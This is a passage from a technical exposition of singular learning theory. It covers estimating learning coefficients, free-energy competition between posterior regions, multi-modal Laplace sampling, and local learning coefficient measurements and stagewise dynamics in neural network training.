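The correction reduces the error in all four cases, but only by a little over half for the mixture. Other bounded terms of the log evidence, such as the effect of the prior, remain, so the correction is not guaranteed to help in every model.

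### Estimating and computing λ

The tempered posterior also gives estimates of λ itself. Watanabe takes the averages of nL_n at two powers β₁ and β₂, both proportional to 1/log n, and divides their difference by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. Another estimator, also due to Imai, multiplies the posterior variance of nL_n by β², because a Gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1 has variance λ. Both estimators have an error of order 1/√(log n), a quantity that is still 0.27 at a million observations. For a²b² and a sample mean of zero, Imai's estimator gives 0.38 at n = 10,000 and 0.42 at n = 10⁶, while the true value is 0.5.

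Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, use this estimator to save computation. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well a model predicts new data. It normally requires draws from the ordinary posterior, while WBIC uses tempered draws. Their equation expresses the expected WAIC through WBIC, λ and ν, so one set of tempered draws is enough for both. But the equation multiplies λ by log n, so the error in the estimate of λ becomes an error of order √(log n) in n times WAIC. Model complexity changes n times WAIC only by a constant amount, so the shortcut may be too imprecise to separate models with similar fits.

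Exact values of λ are known for a growing number of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for any model with two parameters whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial. The method plots the exponents of each term as a point, so that a²b² becomes (2, 2). It then adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point and takes the convex hull of the result. The diagonal enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ. This gives λ = ½ for a²b² and λ = 1 for a² + b².

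The rule can fail in unsuitable coordinates. For K = (b − a²)², the points are (0, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0), the diagonal enters at δ = 4/3, and the rule gives ¾. The correct value is λ = ½, because the optimal parameters form the smooth curve b = a², and substituting v = b − a² turns K into v². The algorithm finds such substitutions in a finite number of steps, whereas earlier procedures sometimes never finished. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues apply it to networks that use the same two weights in every layer, and find that λ can decrease as the number of layers grows.

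Graziani derives λ for larger polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers. Let d be the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetries, such as rescaling one layer and undoing the change in the next. For a source outside the set of functions that degenerate weights can produce, λ equals d/2 if, at every optimal setting of the weights, the function stays constant to first order only along symmetries. If this fails at an optimal setting inside the parameter set, λ is smaller than d/2. So when symmetry is the only source of redundancy, it is enough to count the remaining parameters.

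A model-selection method can choose the right model without approximating the evidence. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) scores causal graphs with WBIC because the ordinary BIC overpenalises graphs with λ < d/2. However, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that the ordinary BIC can still select the correct model in factor analysis, which explains correlated measurements by a few hidden variables. As n grows, the BIC selects the smallest of the models that fit the source equally well, under explicit assumptions about the covariance matrices and the order of the parameter counts. This may not be the model with the largest evidence.

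## What if separate regions compete for the posterior mass?

As the sample size n tends to infinity, every region whose lowest excess loss is positive loses its posterior mass. At finite n, such a region can still hold almost all of the mass if its near-optimal parameters have much more prior mass. To find which region dominates at a given n, we calculate the evidence of each one.

### A free energy for each region

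Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, writes the prior as a sum of N smooth pieces, each covering one region of the parameter set. The evidence is then a sum of N integrals Z_1, …, Z_N, and the posterior probability of region k is Z_k divided by that sum. Let L(θ) be the expected negative log-likelihood per observation, w_k the parameter in region k with the lowest L, and λ_k the learning coefficient at that loss. The free-energy theorem, applied to one region at a time, gives the local free energy

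F_k = −log Z_k ≈ n L(w_k) + λ_k log n

The sum of the Z_k is at least its largest term and at most N times that term. The total free energy F therefore satisfies

smallest F_k − log N ≤ F ≤ smallest F_k

Since N is fixed, F is within a constant of the smallest local free energy. The ratio of the posterior masses of two regions is the exponential of the difference in their free energies, so a difference of 7 gives a ratio of about 1,100.

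The theorem needs the variance condition to hold at each w_k, with the log ratio taken relative to w_k. A correct model guarantees this only at global optima. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that the condition must be checked separately at singular local minima that are not global.

### A crossover near 7,100 observations

Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 at its best point and λ = 2, while region B contains the true parameter, with excess loss 0 and λ = 10. In regular models, these coefficients would correspond to 4 and 20 parameters. The free energies differ by

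F_A − F_B = 0.01 n − 8 log n

This is zero when n/log n = 800, which gives n ≈ 7,100.

| n | 0.01 n | 8 log n | Posterior share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 55.3 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 5,000 | 50 | 68.1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 7,000 | 70 | 70.8 | 0.30 |
| 7,100 | 71 | 70.9 | 0.51 |
| 7,500 | 75 | 71.4 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 73.7 | all but 4 × 10⁻¹² |

B's share rises from 5 to 95 per cent over only about 660 observations. At 5,000 observations, the posterior is already narrow but is concentrated around the wrong parameter, which a statistician could not tell from its width alone.

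The consistency theorems concern the limit of infinite data, so the example doesn't contradict them. The proof for a fixed neighbourhood divides by the prior probability of the near-optimal parameters, which for λ = 10 is of order 0.005¹⁰, or 10⁻²³, at level 0.005. The bound on the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood therefore falls below 1 only after about 10,600 observations.

Watanabe notes that the region with the lowest free energy does not always predict best. If we confine the posterior to one region, the expected prediction error is about the region's excess loss plus λ/n, which is 0.01 + 2/n for A and 10/n for B. The two are equal at n = 800. Beyond that B would predict better, but the posterior stays in A until n = 7,100. At n = 5,000, the expected errors are 0.0104 for A and 0.002 for B.

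For any two regions, the crossover sample size n satisfies n/log n = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss). If A's excess loss were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the crossover would move from 7,100 to about 91,000.

These values are approximate because the formula omits bounded terms, such as the prior density in each region. Each unit of difference in those terms shifts the crossover by about 110 observations. Random variation can shift it further. If the model is correct, the difference in log-likelihood between the best points of A and B has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.01 × 7,100), or 12. A deviation of that size would move the crossover by about 1,300 observations in either direction. In a single growing data set, the mass may switch back and forth between A and B before it settles in B.

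### Exact ties

If two optimal parameters give the same distribution, their likelihoods agree for every sample, so the data cannot distinguish them. In the symmetric mixture with means μ and −μ, each peak keeps half of the posterior mass under a symmetric prior. More generally, two regular peaks share the mass in proportion to the prior density divided by √(det H) at each peak, where H is the Hessian of the loss. If the learning coefficients differ, the ratio of the mass in the region with the smaller coefficient to the mass in the other grows like a power of n. With coefficients of 1 and 3/2, this ratio grows like √n, a factor of 100 at n = 10,000.

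When the optima give different distributions, the posterior can concentrate on the set of optima without ever settling on one of them. Suppose the model allows only two normal distributions with variance 1, one with mean −1 and one with mean 1, and the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Both means have the same expected loss. With equal prior probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities is 2√n Z, where Z is √n times the sample mean and has a standard normal distribution. At n = 10,000, one of the two means has more than 99 per cent of the posterior in about 98 per cent of samples, but chance determines which one. As data accumulate, the sum of the observations changes sign infinitely often, so the posterior keeps moving from one mean to the other.

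Nagayasu and Watanabe derive the free energy for a finite number of optimal distributions. After discarding parameters above a level ε_n with √n ε_n → ∞, they treat each region separately and add up the results. The average free energy is

n L(θ0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The new term, −μ√n, arises because the posterior concentrates near whichever optimum fits the sample best. The log-likelihoods of the optima fluctuate around a common mean by amounts of order √n, and μ is the expected maximum of the corresponding normal variables. For two optima, μ = √(V/(2π)), where V is the variance of the log ratio between their distributions. In the two-mean example, V = 4 and μ = 0.80, so at n = 10,000 the term is −80, while log n is 9.2. The numbers λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the regions' learning coefficients and multiplicities, weighted by the probability that each region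 contains the best-fitting optimum.

Nagayasu and Watanabe give the example of a regression on a trapezoid. The input x is uniform on [−2, 2], and the true function rises from 0 to 1 between −2 and −1, stays at 1, and falls back to 0 between 1 and 2. The model is a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which cannot both rise and fall. The two optimal settings of (a, b) are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The first fits the left slope of the trapezoid and misses the right one, and the second does the reverse. Each optimum is regular on its own, with λ = 1. When the noise has standard deviation 0.2, the formula gives μ ≈ 1.8. At n = 1,000 the extra term is about −56, eight times the size of log n.

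If the prediction loss has an expansion of this kind, it is L(θ0) − μ/(2√n), which is lower than the loss of any single parameter. In the two-mean example, the gain comes from samples in which both means keep a substantial share of the mass. The posterior then averages two distributions, and the average fits the data better than either alone. Such samples have probability of order 1/√n, the same order as the gain.

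### Laplace's method with several peaks

A posterior with several separate peaks is hard to sample. Standard methods move through the parameter set in small steps and rarely cross the stretches of low density between peaks. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, instead fit a normal distribution to every peak and combine them into a weighted mixture. If f is the average negative log-likelihood minus (1/n) times the log prior, the peak at θ_k has a weight proportional to

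exp(−n f(θ_k)) / √(det H_k)

where H_k is the Hessian of f at θ_k. This is Laplace's formula applied to each peak.

Small differences in the height of f at its minima decide the weights of the peaks. One of their examples is f(x) = (x² − 1)² + (x + 1)²/n, which has minima at −1 and close to 1. For large n, the values of nf at these minima differ by about 4, so the peak at −1 keeps about 98.2 per cent of the mass and the peak near 1 keeps about 1.8 per cent. If we replace 1/n with 1/√n, the difference grows like 4√n and all of the mass moves to −1 as n → ∞.

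Under conditions on the tails, the Hellinger distance between the posterior and the mixture is at most

13 d^(3/2) M / (ρ³ √n)

plus an exponentially small term. Here M bounds the third derivatives of f near the peaks and ρ² is a lower bound on the curvature. The proof splits the integral into balls around the peaks and a remainder. The radius of the balls shrinks like n^(−q), with q at least 1/3 and below 1/2, which is Laplace's window again. The bound is small only if d³/n is small, the older and stricter of the two conditions for growing numbers of parameters.

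The mixture is also useful when it is not accurate enough by itself. In importance sampling, we draw parameters from the mixture and weight each draw by the ratio of the posterior density to the mixture density. Egéa and colleagues prove that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would carry the same information, approaches the actual number of draws as n grows. The mixture can also supply proposals for a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which accepts or rejects each proposed parameter so that the resulting sequence follows the posterior. Proposals can then jump between peaks in a single step, and under suitable assumptions the average acceptance probability tends to 1.

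The method requires finding all the peaks first, and the Hessian at each must be invertible. A region whose learning coefficient is below d/2 has flat directions, so no normal distribution fits it.

### Measuring one region of a trained network

Nobody can list the regions for a neural network with millions of weights, but researchers can study the region around the parameter θ* that training has reached. If θ* is a local minimum, its local learning coefficient is the volume exponent λ restricted to a small neighbourhood of θ*.

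Its estimator adapts Watanabe's tempered average. With β = 1/log n and L_n again the average negative log-likelihood, the estimate is

λ̂(θ*) = nβ × ( average of L_n(θ) − L_n(θ*) )

where the average is over a density proportional to

exp( −nβL_n(θ) − ‖θ − θ*‖²/(2r²) )

The last term keeps θ near θ*. A Gaussian pull of width r is easier to combine with gradient-based sampling than a density cut off at a fixed radius. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes small steps that increase this exponent, lowering the loss while staying near θ*. It estimates the loss gradient from a random batch of data and adds normal noise to each step.

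A sampler that uses batches is no longer guaranteed to follow the intended density, so Furman and Lau (2024) tested its results in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. On a small network with two hidden layers, using between 100 and 100,000 data points, the batch method gave nearly the same values as a sampler that uses all the data at every step, and it was much faster on the larger data sets. They then tested it on deep linear networks, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. Miki Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient for these networks, and the estimates matched it for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The formula gives the smallest coefficient among all optimal parameters, whereas Furman and Lau estimated the coefficient at one randomly chosen optimum, so the agreement also suggests that the two are usually close.

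### The width of the pull

The width r has to satisfy two opposing demands. If it is too large, the sampler wanders into other regions, and the estimate no longer describes θ*. If it is too small, the pull rather than the loss determines how far the sampler moves. We can calculate the second effect for a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature c. The direction should contribute ½ to the estimate, but it contributes

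½ × nβcr² / (1 + nβcr²)

With n = 10⁶ and r = 0.1, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.499, while one of curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.21. The estimate therefore understates the contribution of shallow directions by an amount that depends on r.

The problem is worse at a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, because θ* may not be a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, considers a loss that is exactly linear near θ*, with slope g. The estimator above then gives −(nβ)²r²‖g‖². Imai's estimator, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its average, gives +(nβ)²r²‖g‖². Neither value reflects curvature, since the loss has none, and doubling r quadruples both. Cai concludes that the width is part of what the method measures and not just a numerical safeguard.

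Imai's estimator does not need L_n(θ*), a baseline that means little when θ* is not a minimum. But if we evaluate the loss on random batches, differences between the batches add to its variance. Cai evaluates each sampled parameter on several batches, estimates this noise from the spread, and subtracts it. In five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In all five, the corrected estimate fell in the middle of training and then rose, whereas the raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100. The same fall and rise appeared in 19 of 20 cases across four widths, so the turning point seems robust, although the value of the estimate depends on the width.

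*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimates a learning coefficient of about 9.5 for a network with 20,601 parameters trained to solve a heat equation, the same as for a regular model with 19 parameters. Different batch sizes, learning rates and random initialisations gave the same result. However, with n = 256 and r = 1, directions with curvature below about 0.02 contribute less than half of their full share, so 9.5 may understate the coefficient in the limit. A smaller assumed noise level, which gives the same errors more weight, often produced negative estimates. A negative estimate means that the sampler found parameters with a lower loss than θ*, so θ* was not a minimum.

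### Stages of training

Neural networks often learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss that end in sudden drops. A possible explanation, based on the crossover, is that each plateau corresponds to a region and each drop to a move to another region with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to reinforcement learning, replacing excess loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward. The theory concerns a posterior over the network's parameters, but the paper predicts that during actual training, regret falls in steps while the local learning coefficient rises in steps, a pattern called "opposing staircases". In the experiments, a simulated mouse moves through a grid towards a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the grid in the others. The table gives estimates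 averaged over 25 networks.

| Stage | Behaviour | Estimated coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimates rise as predicted, then slowly fall within the third stage while the behaviour hardly changes. Under some training settings, the networks skip the second stage.

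Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive a different prediction, about how much one training example affects the loss on another. They measure this influence by the covariance of the two losses under the posterior. If the posterior is split between two regions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance contains the term

p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss between regions) × (change in the second loss between regions)

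This term is largest when the mass is evenly split (p = ½). If both losses change by 1, it is 0.25 at that point and about 0.01 when one region holds 99 per cent of the mass. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, and it can change sign.

Lee and colleagues confirm both effects in a small linear network that learns to tell animals from plants before it separates mammals from birds. The example "dog" helps the network learn "sparrow" in the early stage and hinders it later. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked. In language models, the influence of some kinds of text changed abruptly at stages that earlier work had identified.

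The obvious objection to all of this work is that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior. Also, n in the crossover formula is the number of observations, but a network can change abruptly while its data set stays the same. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly, and then, after much more training, its predictions suddenly improve.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate two questions. Among regions with nearly zero training loss, the one with the smaller learning coefficient has more posterior mass. The optimiser's dynamics determine when training moves from one region to another. In their account of grokking, the network moves from a memorising region with a higher coefficient to a generalising region with a lower one. The coefficient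 changes in the opposite direction in the staircases of the grid experiment, but grokking fits the same formula, because when losses are nearly equal only the λ log n term separates the regions.

Treating training as approximate sampling has some theoretical support. Cullen and colleagues cite work showing that gradient descent with noisy batches and a constant step size often behaves like sampling from a tempered posterior, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* leaves the exact relationship between the posterior and training as an open problem.

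Training can also proceed in stages without any sampling. *Math for AI safety* describes a solvable case, a deep linear network trained by gradient descent on the expected loss. If the weights start near zero, each component a of the solution follows an equation of the form da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ, where s is its final value and τ is a time constant. Each component stays near zero and then rises quickly to s, and components with larger s rise first. The loss falls in steps even though there is no finite sample, noise or posterior, so plateaus alone are not evidence of a Bayesian crossover.

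The local learning coefficient is also undefined at the plateaus, because they lie at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most t above the saddle's therefore does not shrink to zero as t does, so it has no volume exponent. *Math for AI safety* suggests using the parameters whose loss is within t of the saddle's, above or below. It leaves open whether the resulting exponent rises from one plateau to the next.
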